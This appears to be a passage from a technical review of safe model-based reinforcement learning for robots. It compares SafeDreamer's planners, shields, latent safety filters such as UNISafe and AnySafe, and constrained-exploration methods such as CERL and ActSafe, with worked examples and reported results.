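With a limit of zero, small errors in the cost head would make every sequence exceed the limit, even if the head predicted a cost of only 0.0001 per decision on an empty floor. The planner would then rank sequences by cost in every round of every decision, so its choices would depend on tiny errors rather than progress toward the goal. In an earlier version of the paper, Huang and colleagues report that OSRP and OSRP-Lag struggled to converge in the time allowed at limits of 1 or below.

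A sequence passes the printed test only if its cost is strictly below the limit. In the tasks with a known cost rule, the limit is zero, so even a sequence with zero cost would fail. SafeDreamer's code presumably accepts costs equal to the limit, as OmniSafe's does.

*Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025) criticizes the constrained cross-entropy method for treating its cost estimates as exact. The paper's method, SPOWL, builds on TD-MPC2, an agent outside the Dreamer family that plans in a latent space without reconstructing observations. SPOWL trains a safe policy and, instead of applying a fixed cost limit, its planner gives priority to action sequences that do at least as well as that policy's average rollout on both reward and cost. A constant error in the cost model shifts both cost estimates equally, so it doesn't affect the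 comparison.

A relative test doesn't measure how safe a sequence is, so if the policy's own rollouts are dangerous, a slightly less dangerous plan passes. SPOWL therefore depends on the policy's training to bring the cost down. It uses the policy's action whenever the critics rate the plan's first action as worse on either reward or cost.

### The reward-driven actor

OSRP still trains an actor in imagination, but this actor maximizes only reward and the randomness of its choices, ignoring cost. It suggests action sequences that head for the goal. Purely random sequences seldom do, because 15 independent random actions tend to cancel out and leave the robot near where it started. Huang and colleagues say that the actor speeds up the search and keeps the planner from becoming too conservative. The planner applies the same safety test to the actor's sequences as to the random ones, so it should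 reject any that would drive the robot through a visible hazard.

The actor adds 25 sequences per round to the 500 random ones in tasks whose input is a short list of numbers, but none in the image tasks. The earlier version of the paper lists 25 for every task, so the setting for images must have changed, but the paper doesn't explain why.

The actor affects the planner in image tasks because, in the published algorithm, both critics learn from rollouts in which the actor chooses the actions. The reward critic therefore estimates how much reward the robot would collect after the 15 planned decisions if it ignored hazards from then on. OSRP uses this estimate to rank the safe sequences, so it may favour a sequence that ends with a dangerous shortcut ahead. The planner would detect the danger only when the shortcut came within its horizon.

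### What OSRP-Lag adds

The safety test covers only the next 15 decisions, or 60 simulator steps, so an action sequence can pass even if it steers the robot toward a narrow gap between hazards that the robot would reach on decision 20. Huang and colleagues give this limit as their reason for OSRP-Lag, because the planner may fail to reach zero cost when the robot has to detect hazards beyond the planning horizon.

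OSRP-Lag uses the same safety test but ranks the sequences that pass by J − λ_p J_c instead of the estimated reward J. Here J_c is a λ-return for cost that includes the cost critic's estimate of cost after the horizon, and the PID controller sets the multiplier λ_p.

If the long-term cost estimates in the table's example are 60 for C, 5 for D and 2 for E, then with a multiplier of 0.1 their scores are 3, 6.5 and 3.8. The elites are D and E, whereas OSRP would choose C and D.

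The critic affects only this ranking. SafeDreamer leaves it out of the safety test so that critic errors can't make the planner reject safe sequences or accept unsafe ones. When too few sequences pass, the planner uses neither the critic nor the multiplier.

OSRP-Lag is probably more cautious than its formula suggests. Its cost critic also learns from the actor that ignores hazards, so it estimates costs beyond the planning horizon as if the robot would then ignore hazards, when the real robot would keep planning. OSRP-Lag may also normally run at maximum caution after training, since Huang and colleagues' instructions for evaluating the released model start the multiplier at its ceiling of 0.1.

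### Which variant did better where

Huang and colleagues compare their variants on image tasks, with five training runs each. They report the differences as training curves and offer tentative explanations:

| Task | Result | Authors' explanation |
|---|---|---|
| SafetyPointButton1 | OSRP earned more reward than BSRP-Lag | Planning lets the agent predict the moving obstacles in real time |
| SafetyPointPush1 | BSRP-Lag learned the best strategy, while OSRP and OSRP-Lag had difficulty finding it | The planner tries too few sequences, and they are too short |
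| SafetyPointGoal2 | OSRP-Lag was more conservative than OSRP | The cost critic takes long-term cost into account |

The best strategy in the Push task is for the robot to wedge its head into a gap in the middle of the box, which lets it push quickly. This is hard to find by random search. The Point robot has two controls, so an action sequence has 30 numbers, and few sequences would line the head up with the gap and then push. BSRP-Lag's actor can learn the manoeuvre gradually over many training updates. Huang and colleagues suggest that background planning may suit static environments that demand precise movements.

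The planner may also have difficulty because, in image tasks, it never tries action sequences suggested by the actor. OSRP's actor has the same objective as DreamerV3's, and DreamerV3 matched SafeDreamer's reward on this task, so the actor might have learned to use the gap. Adding 25 of the actor's sequences per round would be an easy test, as would a run with more sequences or a longer horizon. The paper includes neither, so its explanation remains a guess.

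The explanation for the Button task is plausible, but BSRP-Lag's latent state also contains information about moving obstacles, and its actor receives a new image at every decision. Planning adds an explicit prediction for the current arrangement of obstacles, whereas the actor must rely on what it learned from earlier arrangements.

The earlier version of the paper reports that OSRP-Lag's cost rate during training was 33.3% lower than OSRP's and 30.4% lower than BSRP-Lag's. These figures imply that OSRP's cost rate was about 4% higher than BSRP-Lag's, so planning alone did not make training safer than a trained policy did. The improvement came when planning also used the cost critic and the multiplier. It may not be exactly the same in the final version, which lowered the multiplier's cap from 0.75 to 0.1, changed two of the PID gains and removed the actor's sequences from the image tasks.

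### Planning without critics

The LAMBDA paper (As et al.) tested planning before SafeDreamer. It kept LAMBDA's world model but replaced the trained policy with CEM-MPC, a cross-entropy planner that rejected unsafe action sequences and maximised reward over the rest. CEM-MPC did considerably worse than LAMBDA.

The planner had no critics, so it didn't count rewards beyond its horizon. Yarden As and colleagues believe that it failed to find the goal when the goal was out of view. A robot in that position has to turn around first, and it earns no reward until the goal appears and it starts moving towards it. If this takes longer than the horizon, the planner scores turning no higher than any other safe movement. LAMBDA's policy did learn to turn, because its critic estimated the value of what came after the horizon.

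The ablation changes both the search before each action and the use of critics, so it can't show that a trained policy is better than planning in general. OSRP combines planning with a reward critic, and its success suggests that the missing critic was CEM-MPC's main problem, but SafeDreamer's newer world model and rear camera may also have helped.

Huang and colleagues also removed model error from the comparison by testing a planner that used the real simulator as its model. It used 150 sequences, a horizon of 15 and six rounds, but no critics. In the earlier version of the paper, this planner reached nearly zero cost with a high reward on SafetyPointGoal1, but it struggled to stay safe on SafetyPointButton1, which has moving obstacles, even with perfect predictions over its short horizon.

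The authors blame the lack of a cost critic. That is hard to reconcile with the results for OSRP, which doesn't use a cost critic to choose actions either but, like the other SafeDreamer variants, converged to nearly zero cost in the image tasks. The smaller number of sequences or the missing reward critic could also account for the difference. Like OSRP, a second planner in OmniSafe adds an estimate of value after the horizon to the reward but not to the cost. It partly compensates for this imbalance by using the highest cost that any of its models predicts at each step.

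### How long a decision takes

Huang and colleagues call online planning time-consuming but don't report how long a decision takes. *Nightmare Dreamer*, by Oseni, Wang and colleagues, cites SafeDreamer's heavy computation at decision time as a limitation but also gives no measurement.

A graphics processor can compute the 500 imagined sequences in parallel, but the 15 steps in each sequence must run one after another, as must the six rounds. By this rough estimate, a real robot using the planner would need to run at least 90 world-model steps in a row for each decision, while BSRP-Lag would need one pass through the encoder and the actor.

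For the Point robot in Safety Gym, As and colleagues give a simulator time step of 0.002 seconds. If each of the four repeated actions lasts one time step, the planner has 8 milliseconds per decision, or less than 0.09 milliseconds per world-model step. Safety Gym runs a varying number of time steps between observations, so the planner actually has longer. If that number averaged ten, it would have 80 milliseconds. Planning time doesn't affect the benchmark scores because the simulator pauses until the planner has finished, but the obstacles around a real robot would keep moving during planning.

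### Adding uncertainty to the plan

OSRP relies on a single world model and doesn't account for uncertainty in its predictions, which leaves it open to the model exploitation that LAMBDA's pessimism is meant to counter. Suppose 100 of the 500 sequences cut through a hazard and the cost head misses the hazard in two of them. Those two pass the safety test, and because they take the shortcut, they probably rank near the top for reward. Replanning may correct the error when the agent is closer to the hazard, but not if the cost head misses that type of hazard at any distance.

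*Evidential Latent World Models for Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this problem with MUARL, a method that adds uncertainty estimates to TD-MPC2. MUARL uses evidential deep learning, in which a network outputs a prediction and a measure of how much evidence supports it. One pass through the network separates epistemic uncertainty from the randomness of the environment, so unlike LAMBDA, MUARL doesn't need several models.

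MUARL's planner resembles the cross-entropy method but gives better action sequences more weight when it updates its sampling distribution. It has two constraints, one on predicted cost and one on model uncertainty, each with its own adaptive Lagrange multiplier. A sequence can therefore rank lower either because the model predicts a collision or because its predictions of where the sequence leads are too uncertain.

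In a navigation task with a simulated car, MUARL's uncertainty estimates were much better for detecting unfamiliar situations than those from ensembles or normalizing flows, which model probability distributions. On Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks, MUARL's variants met the safety constraint more often and had lower total costs than model-free baselines and other model-based methods, with competitive task performance. The paper describes the extra computation as modest.

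Penalising uncertainty can also make planning less safe. *Learning from World Feedback* (2026) tested planners with four types of world model and reports that penalising the model's uncertainty about movement raised the collision rate from 26% to 34%. If the model is less certain about an empty area that the robot has rarely visited than about a familiar but cluttered corridor, the penalty pushes the robot towards the clutter. The paper recommends measuring danger more directly, for example by the distance to the nearest obstacle or the time left before a collision. MUARL's separate constraint on predicted cost offers some protection against this failure, as long as the cost model predicts a high cost near the clutter.

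## Checks that override unsafe actions

SafeDreamer's planner searches for a new action before every move. A shield instead lets a policy trained mainly for reward propose each action, and replaces that action only when the world model predicts danger.

Classical shields come from formal verification and can guarantee that an agent never enters a forbidden state, but only if somebody supplies an accurate model of everything in the environment that affects safety. The shields below use a learned world model instead, so they don't have that guarantee.

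### Latent shielding

He, León and Belardinelli (2021), in *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?*, added a shield to Dreamer. They train a classifier with the world model to label each latent state safe or unsafe. Before each action, the shield works as follows:

1. The world model imagines 10 or 20 short rollouts that start with the proposed action and continue with the agent's own policy.
2. The shield calculates the share of rollouts that contain an unsafe state.
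3. If this share exceeds a threshold, the shield tries other actions until it finds one that leads to a safe rollout. If it finds none, it picks an action at random.

The shield looks two steps ahead in a grid world and six in a driving task, where a car must stop as close as possible to a cliff edge. In the driving task, with 10 rollouts and a threshold of 0.15, two unsafe rollouts are enough to trigger an override.

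An untrained classifier may label every state unsafe. The shield then blocks exploration, so the agent never collects the data that would correct the classifier. He et al. therefore introduce the shield gradually. In the grid world, it is off for the first 10 episodes, then on in every third episode, later in every second, and in every episode after the 30th. Agents trained with this schedule earned more reward over the first 100 episodes than agents shielded from the start, but they had no protection in the first 10 episodes, when they were least skilled.

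In a fixed grid, the shield cut violations from 2.25 to 0.30 per test episode, and from 2,306 to 1,262 over all of training. When the grid varied, test violations fell from 33.7 to 4.5 per episode, but training violations fell only from 15,309 to 14,018. A shield that could query the real simulator prevented every violation in both versions.

He and colleagues also replace the reward with a penalty whenever a violation occurs or the shield overrides an action. This trains the policy itself to avoid danger, so some of the improvement may come from the penalty rather than the overrides.

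### Approximate model-based shielding

Approximate model-based shielding (AMBS) predicts further ahead and has a trained backup policy. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* introduced the idea with DreamerV2, and *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) developed it with DreamerV3. The backup policy learns in imagination to minimise cost, without using reward. Two safety critics estimate the future cost of continuing with the reward-seeking policy, and the shield uses the lower estimate to avoid being too cautious.

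Before each action, the world model generates 512 imagined rollouts of 15 steps. For each rollout, the shield adds up the discounted predicted costs and the critics' estimate of later costs, which extends the look-ahead to 30 steps. If a violation has cost C, one that is certain to occur within 30 steps adds at least γ²⁹C to the total, or about 92% of C with DreamerV3's usual discount. The shield counts a rollout as safe if its total is below γ²⁹C.

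The shield accepts the proposed action if the share of safe rollouts is at least 1 − Δ + ε. Δ, the acceptable probability of a violation, is set to 0.1, and ε, a margin for estimation error, is set to 0.09. At least 99% of the rollouts must therefore be safe, so six unsafe rollouts out of 512 trigger an override. The backup policy then chooses the action, which is not checked.

This procedure can lose information about uncertain hazards. Suppose the latent state doesn't show whether a step is unsafe, so the cost head predicts 0.5C. If the predicted cost is zero for the rest of the rollout, the total is well below the threshold and the rollout counts as safe. All 512 rollouts could pass this way, despite a 50% chance of a violation.

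### How many rollouts the estimate needs

With a perfect model, the share of safe rollouts is within ε of the true probability, with a chance of at least 1 − δ, if the number of rollouts m satisfies Hoeffding's inequality:

$$m\ge\frac{1}{2\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

A learned model adds its own error. If half of ε has to cover the model's mistakes, only ε/2 remains for sampling error, which quadruples the number of rollouts:

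$$m\ge\frac{2}{\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

The model's mistakes must also fit into their half. Over n steps, a total variation of e per step can change the probability of a safe trajectory by up to ne, so e must be at most ε/(2n) in every state. (The 2023 paper prints ε/n, which fits a convention that makes total variation twice as large.) For a 30-step look-ahead and δ = 5%, the requirements are:

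| Allowed error ε | Rollouts, perfect model | Rollouts, learned model | Largest model error per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 228 | 911 | 0.0015 |
| 0.05 | 738 | 2,952 | 0.0008 |
| 0.01 | 18,445 | 73,778 | 0.00017 |

With AMBS's 512 rollouts and ε = 0.09, the chance that the safety estimate is off by more than ε is at most 0.05% for a perfect model and 25% for a learned one. The chance of overestimating safety by that much, which is the dangerous error, is at most half as large, or about 13% for a learned model.

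The condition on the model is much harder to meet. *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2024) restates it as a limit of ε²/(2n²) on the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With the numbers above, the limit is 0.0000045 nats, far below the 1 nat that DreamerV3's training allows.

Goodall and Belardinelli point out that the model may need this accuracy only in states that matter for safety. Their bound does not account for errors in the safety critics, which supply half of the look-ahead.

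### Results on Atari and Safety Gym

In the DreamerV2 experiments, shielding reduced violations during training by 27% in the shooting game Assault and by 69% in the submarine game Seaquest. With DreamerV3, Goodall and Belardinelli tested five games, each with its own safety rules, such as not getting hit. They trained each agent once, for 10 million steps, and counted these violations:

| Game | DreamerV3 | DreamerV3 with a Lagrangian penalty | DreamerV3 with AMBS |
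|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 18,745 | 16,802 | 12,638 |
| Double Dunk | 877,499 | 359,018 | 66,248 |
| Enduro | 167,933 | 174,217 | 132,147 |
| Kung Fu Master | 427,476 | 567,559 | 10,936 |
| Seaquest | 73,641 | 64,679 | 40,147 |

The shielded agent's best score was about three times DreamerV3's in Assault and 30 times DreamerV3's in Seaquest. In these games, avoiding harm also helps the agent score, so the results don't show how AMBS handles a conflict between safety and reward. Each game had only one training run, so chance may explain some of the differences.

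In Safety Gym, reward and safety do conflict, because the fastest route to a goal may cross a hazard. Unmodified AMBS gave widely varying returns there. Goodall and Belardinelli suspect that the reward-seeking policy steers into the hazard, the backup policy brakes, and the cycle repeats. The reward-seeking policy can't learn from this, because it trains on imagined rollouts without a shield.

Their remedy is to include cost in the reward-seeking policy's training after all. The simplest version subtracts a fixed multiple of the predicted cost from the return. Another also reduces the influence of reward in imagined rollouts that contain a violation, so the policy doesn't learn to repeat rewarding but unsafe behaviour. The following table compares the simplest version with a Lagrangian DreamerV3, averaged over five runs:

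| Task | Training steps | Return, AMBS | Return, Lagrangian | Violations, AMBS | Violations, Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 1 million | 17.3 | 19.2 | 9,354 | 24,996 |
| PointGoal2 | 1.5 million | 10.6 | 15.8 | 29,720 | 52,157 |
| CarGoal1 | 1 million | 8.9 | 11.2 | 11,423 | 28,639 |

AMBS had 43–63% fewer violations but a lower return on every task. A Lagrangian agent is not trained to reduce cost below its limit, so part of the gap reflects different training objectives. The comparison also lacks an agent with the same fixed penalty but no shield, which would show how much the overrides contribute.

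In a longer run of 10 million steps on PointGoal1, the version with the simple penalty became unstable. The version that discounts rewards from unsafe rollouts stayed more stable and reached a return of 18.7, close to the Lagrangian agent's 19.7.

### Nightmare Dreamer's two actors

A backup policy that only minimises cost may stop the robot and leave it stopped. Nightmare Dreamer (Oseni et al.) tries to avoid this by training its backup policy, the safe actor, to imitate its reward-seeking policy, the control actor.

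Before each action, the world model predicts the cost of the current step and of a fixed number of future steps if the control actor continued. If these costs add up to more than a safety budget, the safe actor chooses the action. For example, predicted costs of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 add up to 1.2, so the safe actor takes over if the budget is 1.

This switch is simpler than AMBS's test. The published algorithm imagines a single rollout, so a lucky or unlucky sample can determine which policy acts. It also has no critic to estimate costs beyond the end of the rollout. Because it adds up costs, it treats ten steps with a 10% risk each the same as one certain violation.

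The imitation works through a discriminator, a network that receives a state and an action and learns to tell which actor chose the action. Its output is 1 for the control actor and 0 for the safe actor. The safe actor minimises this loss:

$$\mathcal L=\sum_t\Big(\lambda_p C^\lambda_t-D(a_t,s_t)-\eta\,\mathrm H\Big)$$

The first term is the λ-return for cost, weighted by a Lagrange multiplier. D is the discriminator's output, and H is the entropy of the policy, with weight η. The safe actor therefore does best by choosing low-cost actions that resemble the control actor's. Near a boundary, it might follow the control actor's path but turn slightly earlier. Oseni and colleagues report that using the discriminator worked better than training the safe actor to copy the control actor's actions directly.

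The multiplier depends on the average cost over the last 50 steps. The printed update lowers the multiplier when this cost exceeds the budget, which would make the safe actor less careful when it should be more careful, so the sign is presumably a misprint. Oseni and colleagues tested Nightmare Dreamer only on Circle tasks, which penalise the robot for crossing a boundary, and report nearly zero cost.

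### Latent safety filters

AMBS and Nightmare Dreamer predict what will happen if the reward-seeking policy continues. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) instead presents a latent safety filter, a shield that checks whether the robot could still avoid failure if it did everything possible from now on. The filter uses Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, to make this check.

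The method's unsafe set contains both failures and states that make failure inevitable. If a robot arm is holding an open bag of Skittles, a state with sweets on the table is a failure. A state in which the arm has just jerked the closed end of the bag upwards is also unsafe, because the sweets will fall out whatever the arm does next.

A classifier gives every latent state z a margin ℓ(z), which is negative if the state is a failure. The value function V then satisfies:

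$$V(z)=\min\Big\{\ell(z),\;\max_a \mathbb E\big[V(z')\big]\Big\}$$

Here z′ is the next latent state after action a. Without randomness, V is the lowest margin on the best available path, so a negative value means that the robot can no longer avoid failure. Suppose two cars are half a metre from a pillar, the margin is the distance to it in metres, and both cars brake as hard as they can:

| Car | Margin now | After 1 step | After 2 steps | After 3 steps | V |
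|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Fast | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

Both cars have the same margin now, but only the slow one can still stop in time. If the slow car's policy would drive on into the pillar, a shield that adds up predicted cost may take over immediately, while a reachability filter can wait because braking will still work a moment later. V also depends only on the worst moment, whereas a cost total grows with the length of a collision.

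Nakamura and colleagues train the value function and a backup policy in imagination, using a discount that stabilizes learning. When the robot acts, the world model imagines only one step with the proposed action, and the value function accounts for everything after that step. If the value of the resulting state is above a small threshold, the robot takes the proposed action. Otherwise, the backup policy acts.

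One test compared the filter with an exact solution for a simulated car that had to avoid an obstacle. Using an RSSM trained on images, the filter labeled states as safe or unsafe with an F1 score of 0.984, compared with 0.987 for a filter that knew the car's true position and dynamics. Of 250 starting states from which the car could avoid the obstacle, the image-based filter's backup policy succeeded from 240 and the other filter's from 246.

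In a second simulation, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without toppling them. In one recorded sequence, the value function flagged the danger at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip. The classifier detected a failure only at step 28, after they had fallen. Over 50 trials with a DreamerV3 task policy, the results were:

| Method | Success | Red block toppled | Unfinished |
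|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Risk critic, threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Risk critic, threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The risk critic uses the same world model and classifier but estimates a discounted probability of failure. Its poor result at the stricter threshold suggests that such probabilities are hard to turn into a good trigger, although the experiment tested only two. The filter prevented eight failures, about half of the total.

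The Skittles experiment used a real robot arm and DINO-WM, a world model that predicts features from a pretrained image network. A policy trained on bad demonstrations spilled Skittles in 11 of 15 trials without the filter and in 4 with it, and 3 of those 4 spills involved only one Skittle each. A policy trained on good demonstrations spilled a single Skittle once with the filter and once without it, so the filter's added caution didn't stop the policy from working.

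### Unfamiliar states and new constraints

A latent safety filter can miss a danger that is absent from its world model's training data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a world model for a simulated car, trained without any drives into one forbidden region. When the model simulated the car entering this region, the next predicted image showed the car in a safe place, so the filter did not intervene.

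Their method, UNISafe, treats highly uncertain predictions as failures. An ensemble of networks predicts the next latent state, and the disagreement between them measures epistemic uncertainty u. The filter uses a new margin:

$$\tilde\ell=\min\big\{\ell(z),\;\kappa(\epsilon-u)\big\}$$

Here ε is the highest acceptable uncertainty and κ is a positive scaling factor. The margin becomes negative if the model predicts a known failure or if its uncertainty exceeds ε. Reachability analysis then finds the states from which the robot can't avoid a negative margin.

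UNISafe measures the uncertainty of each step, including the action, because an impossible jump may end in a familiar state. In a test with a forbidden region missing from the training data, this approach identified 95% of unsafe states, compared with 56% for a measure of how unusual the latent state was. The method also offers some protection against the problem that Berger and colleagues found, where disagreement shrinks as a rollout drifts back to familiar states. UNISafe counts the whole path as a failure if one step is highly uncertain, even if later steps look familiar.

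Seo and colleagues choose ε using conformal prediction, which sets a threshold from examples held back from training. This limits how often the filter flags familiar steps as unfamiliar, but doesn't guarantee that it will flag unfamiliar ones. The prediction for a familiar step can still be wrong.

They tested UNISafe with a DreamerV3 policy in 1,000 simulated trials, in which an arm had to pull out the middle block of a stack:

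| Method | Success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Latent safety filter | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| UNISafe, counting randomness as uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% |

UNISafe intervened about five times as often as the ordinary filter. The last version had slightly fewer failures but often didn't finish the task, which shows why it matters to separate lack of data from randomness. In a test with a real robot playing Jenga, Seo and colleagues replayed 50 action sequences that had knocked over the tower. The tower fell less often with UNISafe than with the ordinary filter.

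These filters use a fixed definition of failure, but a user's wishes may change. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user specify a failure with an image, such as one of a table with objects in a forbidden area. A small network turns latent states into vectors that are close together when the situations are similar. The filter then keeps the vector for the robot's state from getting too close to the vector for the user's image. Conformal prediction uses labelled examples to set the required distance.

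During training, any recorded image can serve as the forbidden one. In the simulated driving task, AnySafe had a balanced accuracy of 94.2%, nearly as high as the 96.5% of a filter trained for one fixed obstacle. When it compared raw latent states instead of the learned vectors, accuracy fell to 75.5%. On a real robot arm that swept objects across a table, one AnySafe filter also recognised a forbidden area between two others, which filters trained for specific areas missed. AnySafe still depends on labels for how similar situations are, and Agrawal and colleagues don't claim that it works for images unlike those in the training data.

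### When the policy and the shield share a model

In a Dreamer agent, the shield usually relies on the same world model used to train the policy. If the model doesn't recognise a glass vase, the policy may steer through it and the shield will predict no danger. Model exploitation makes this worse by drawing the policy towards hazards that the model misses. If the shield rarely intervenes, the policy may therefore be safe, or the model may be failing to predict the hazards.

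Some model errors make the filter too cautious rather than unsafe. Nakamura and colleagues trained one world model on data from a car that never turned right, and the filter labelled states unsafe if only a right turn could prevent a collision. UNISafe deliberately errs in this direction by treating situations that the training data covers poorly as dangerous.

*When World Models Lie* (2026) proposes a filter that learns from its prediction errors while the robot is running. After each step, it compares the predicted latent state with the one inferred from the new observation. It uses recent errors to calculate a set of latent states the robot might be in, then uses the lowest safety value in that set, so larger errors make the filter more cautious. This should help when the model mispredicts how the robot moves, but not when the encoder misses the hazard, because the predicted and inferred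 states can then match.

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) examines this second problem. If a safe state and an unsafe one share the same latent state, the filter must treat them alike, so it either blocks a safe action or allows an unsafe one. The paper compares using safety labels in a classifier added to a finished world model, in the world model's own training, and in a separate encoder beside it. Unlike an added classifier, a separate encoder can retain information that the policy's model lacks, which makes the shield more independent.

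Different sensors could add more independence. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) compares filters that use a camera, a laser scanner (LiDAR) or both, and tests a camera-based filter on a real Unitree G1 humanoid robot.

Ordinary sampling can also miss a rare accident that the model is able to predict. If an action leads to an accident 1% of the time, 20 rollouts from a perfect model have only an 18% chance of including one. *STRESSDREAM* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) searches for such outcomes directly. It adjusts the random noise from which a video world model generates its prediction, to steer the prediction towards an event described in words, such as a spill. A second objective keeps the noise typical of what the model saw in training, so that the video remains plausible. This search raised the share of failures detected from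 54% to 94%, and using the results to choose safer actions raised a robot policy's success rate from 39% to 71%. The method needs a different kind of world model from Dreamer's RSSM, and it can't find an accident that the model can't generate.

According to *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), existing shields based on sampling or learned latent states generally lack formal guarantees for a finite amount of data. The paper's shield uses a set of plausible transition probabilities instead of a single estimate, and it guarantees safety with high confidence during and after training. The experiments show that shields built from single estimates can violate the safety requirement.

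In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) recompute their shield as the agent explores and its estimates of the transition probabilities improve. The shield may be very cautious at first and then become less restrictive. Latent shielding instead leaves the agent unprotected until the model has improved. But a cautious shield can also keep the agent from getting the experience it needs, and Brorholt and colleagues describe balancing exploration and safety as one of the main challenges of their approach.

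## Limiting costs during training

A shield can reject a dangerous action only if its model predicts the danger, and an untrained model can't distinguish a hazard from bare floor. To learn the difference, the agent needs examples of unsafe steps or knowledge supplied in another form. An agent that collects the examples itself may collide many times before it learns a safe policy. Yarden As and colleagues left safety during learning as an open question for LAMBDA, and As has since returned to it in several papers.

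*Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization* (As, Krause and Sukhija, 2024) introduced CERL, a method that requires the policy to meet the cost limit in every round of training, not just at the end. In the paper's Safety Gym tests, LAMBDA and constrained policy optimization (CPO), a standard method without a world model, each needed about 1.5 million steps, or 1,500 episodes, before meeting the limit.

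Limiting costs during training can be divided into three tasks: estimating which policies are safe under pessimistic assumptions, improving the policy within that set, and enlarging the set. CERL mainly addresses the first two, using an ensemble of RSSMs and a log barrier instead of a Lagrange multiplier. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija et al., 2024) added the third.

### How ActSafe enlarges its safe set

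In ActSafe's theory, the next state is an unknown function of the current state and action, plus random noise. The agent's model predicts this function and gives an uncertainty σ for each prediction. Any function that stays within a set multiple of σ from the predictions counts as plausible. The pessimistic cost P of a policy is its expected cost return under the worst plausible function. The algorithm works as follows:

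1. It starts with a set of policies known to be safe, for example from a simulator or demonstrations.
2. It adds any policy π that is close enough to a policy π′ already in the set, which means that P(π′) + D(π, π′) ≤ d.
3. It picks the policy in the set that should visit the states and actions with the most model uncertainty, and runs it for one episode.
4. It updates the model and returns to step 2.
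5. After a fixed number of episodes, it stops exploring and maximises reward within the set.

D measures how far two policies' actions differ and how much extra cost the difference could cause. If the cost limit is 25 and a known policy has a pessimistic cost of 18, a new policy can be added only when its D from the known policy is at most 7. If more data lowers the pessimistic cost to 12, D can be as large as 13.

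Steps 3 and 4 ignore the task's reward. Suppose the best route to the goal passes through a gap between two hazards, and the model's predictions there are too uncertain to rule out a collision. An agent that only seeks reward keeps taking a familiar detour, so it never collects the data that would show the gap to be safe. ActSafe explores the uncertain edges of its current safe set, which can eventually expand the set to include the gap.

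### The theorem and its assumptions

ActSafe's safety theorem rests on four main assumptions:

- The dynamics and the cost are Lipschitz, so a small change in state or action has a proportionally small effect, and all policies are continuous.
- The noise is Gaussian, with the same variance everywhere.
- The model is calibrated. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true dynamics stay within its stated uncertainty for every state, action and episode.
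- At least one policy is known to be safe at the start.

The theory also assumes the reward and cost functions are known. A Gaussian process predicts a function's value at a new point from its values at similar points. It is calibrated if the true dynamics are smooth enough.

Under these assumptions, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy that ActSafe runs has an expected cost return within the limit. A single episode can still exceed the limit. After enough exploration, ActSafe also finds a policy whose return is within ε of the best in the part of the safe set that it can reach in H expansions. It cannot reach a better policy if no chain of safe policies leads there.

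The required number of exploration episodes n satisfies:

$$\frac{n}{\gamma_n\beta_n^4}\ge\frac{K\,(H+1)\,T^6}{\epsilon^2}$$

T is the episode length, K collects the constants, β is the multiple of σ that defines plausible functions, and γ measures how much the data can reveal about the dynamics. Doubling the episode length multiplies the right-hand side by 64.

The distance D is also very strict. Suppose T = 1,000, the maximum cost is 1 per step, and a new policy's actions differ from the old one's by the same amount everywhere. To keep D below 7, this difference can shift the next state by at most about seven millionths of the noise's standard deviation. The idealised algorithm is difficult to implement for continuous states and actions, according to As and colleagues. Their practical version drops D and accepts any policy whose pessimistic cost is within the limit.

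### A barrier instead of a multiplier

To keep the policy within the limit while it improves, CERL and the visual version of ActSafe use log-barrier optimisation. For one constraint, the policy maximises:

$$B(\pi)=J(\pi)+\eta\log\big(d-J_c(\pi)\big)\qquad \nabla B=\nabla J-\frac{\eta}{d-J_c}\,\nabla J_c$$

The bracket is the safety margin, and η sets the barrier's strength. The fraction in the gradient works like a Lagrange multiplier, but it depends only on the current margin and has no memory of past costs. (The CERL paper prints the barrier with the opposite sign, which would pull the policy towards the limit.) With η = 1 and a limit of 25, the price on cost is:

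| Expected cost | Margin | Price on cost |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.2 |
| 24 | 1 | 1 |
| 24.9 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 25 | 0 | Undefined |

Suppose a number x controls how boldly a robot drives, and its return and cost return both equal x. Training starts at x = 5, and the cost limit is 25. An ordinary multiplier λ_p that starts at zero stays there until x passes 25. If x then changes at a rate of 1 − λ_p and λ_p changes at a rate of 0.04(x − 25), x keeps swinging between 20 and 30. With the barrier, x rises to 24, where the penalty per unit of cost return reaches 1, and stops. The robot's return is then one unit below the most the limit allows, but its cost return never exceeds the limit.

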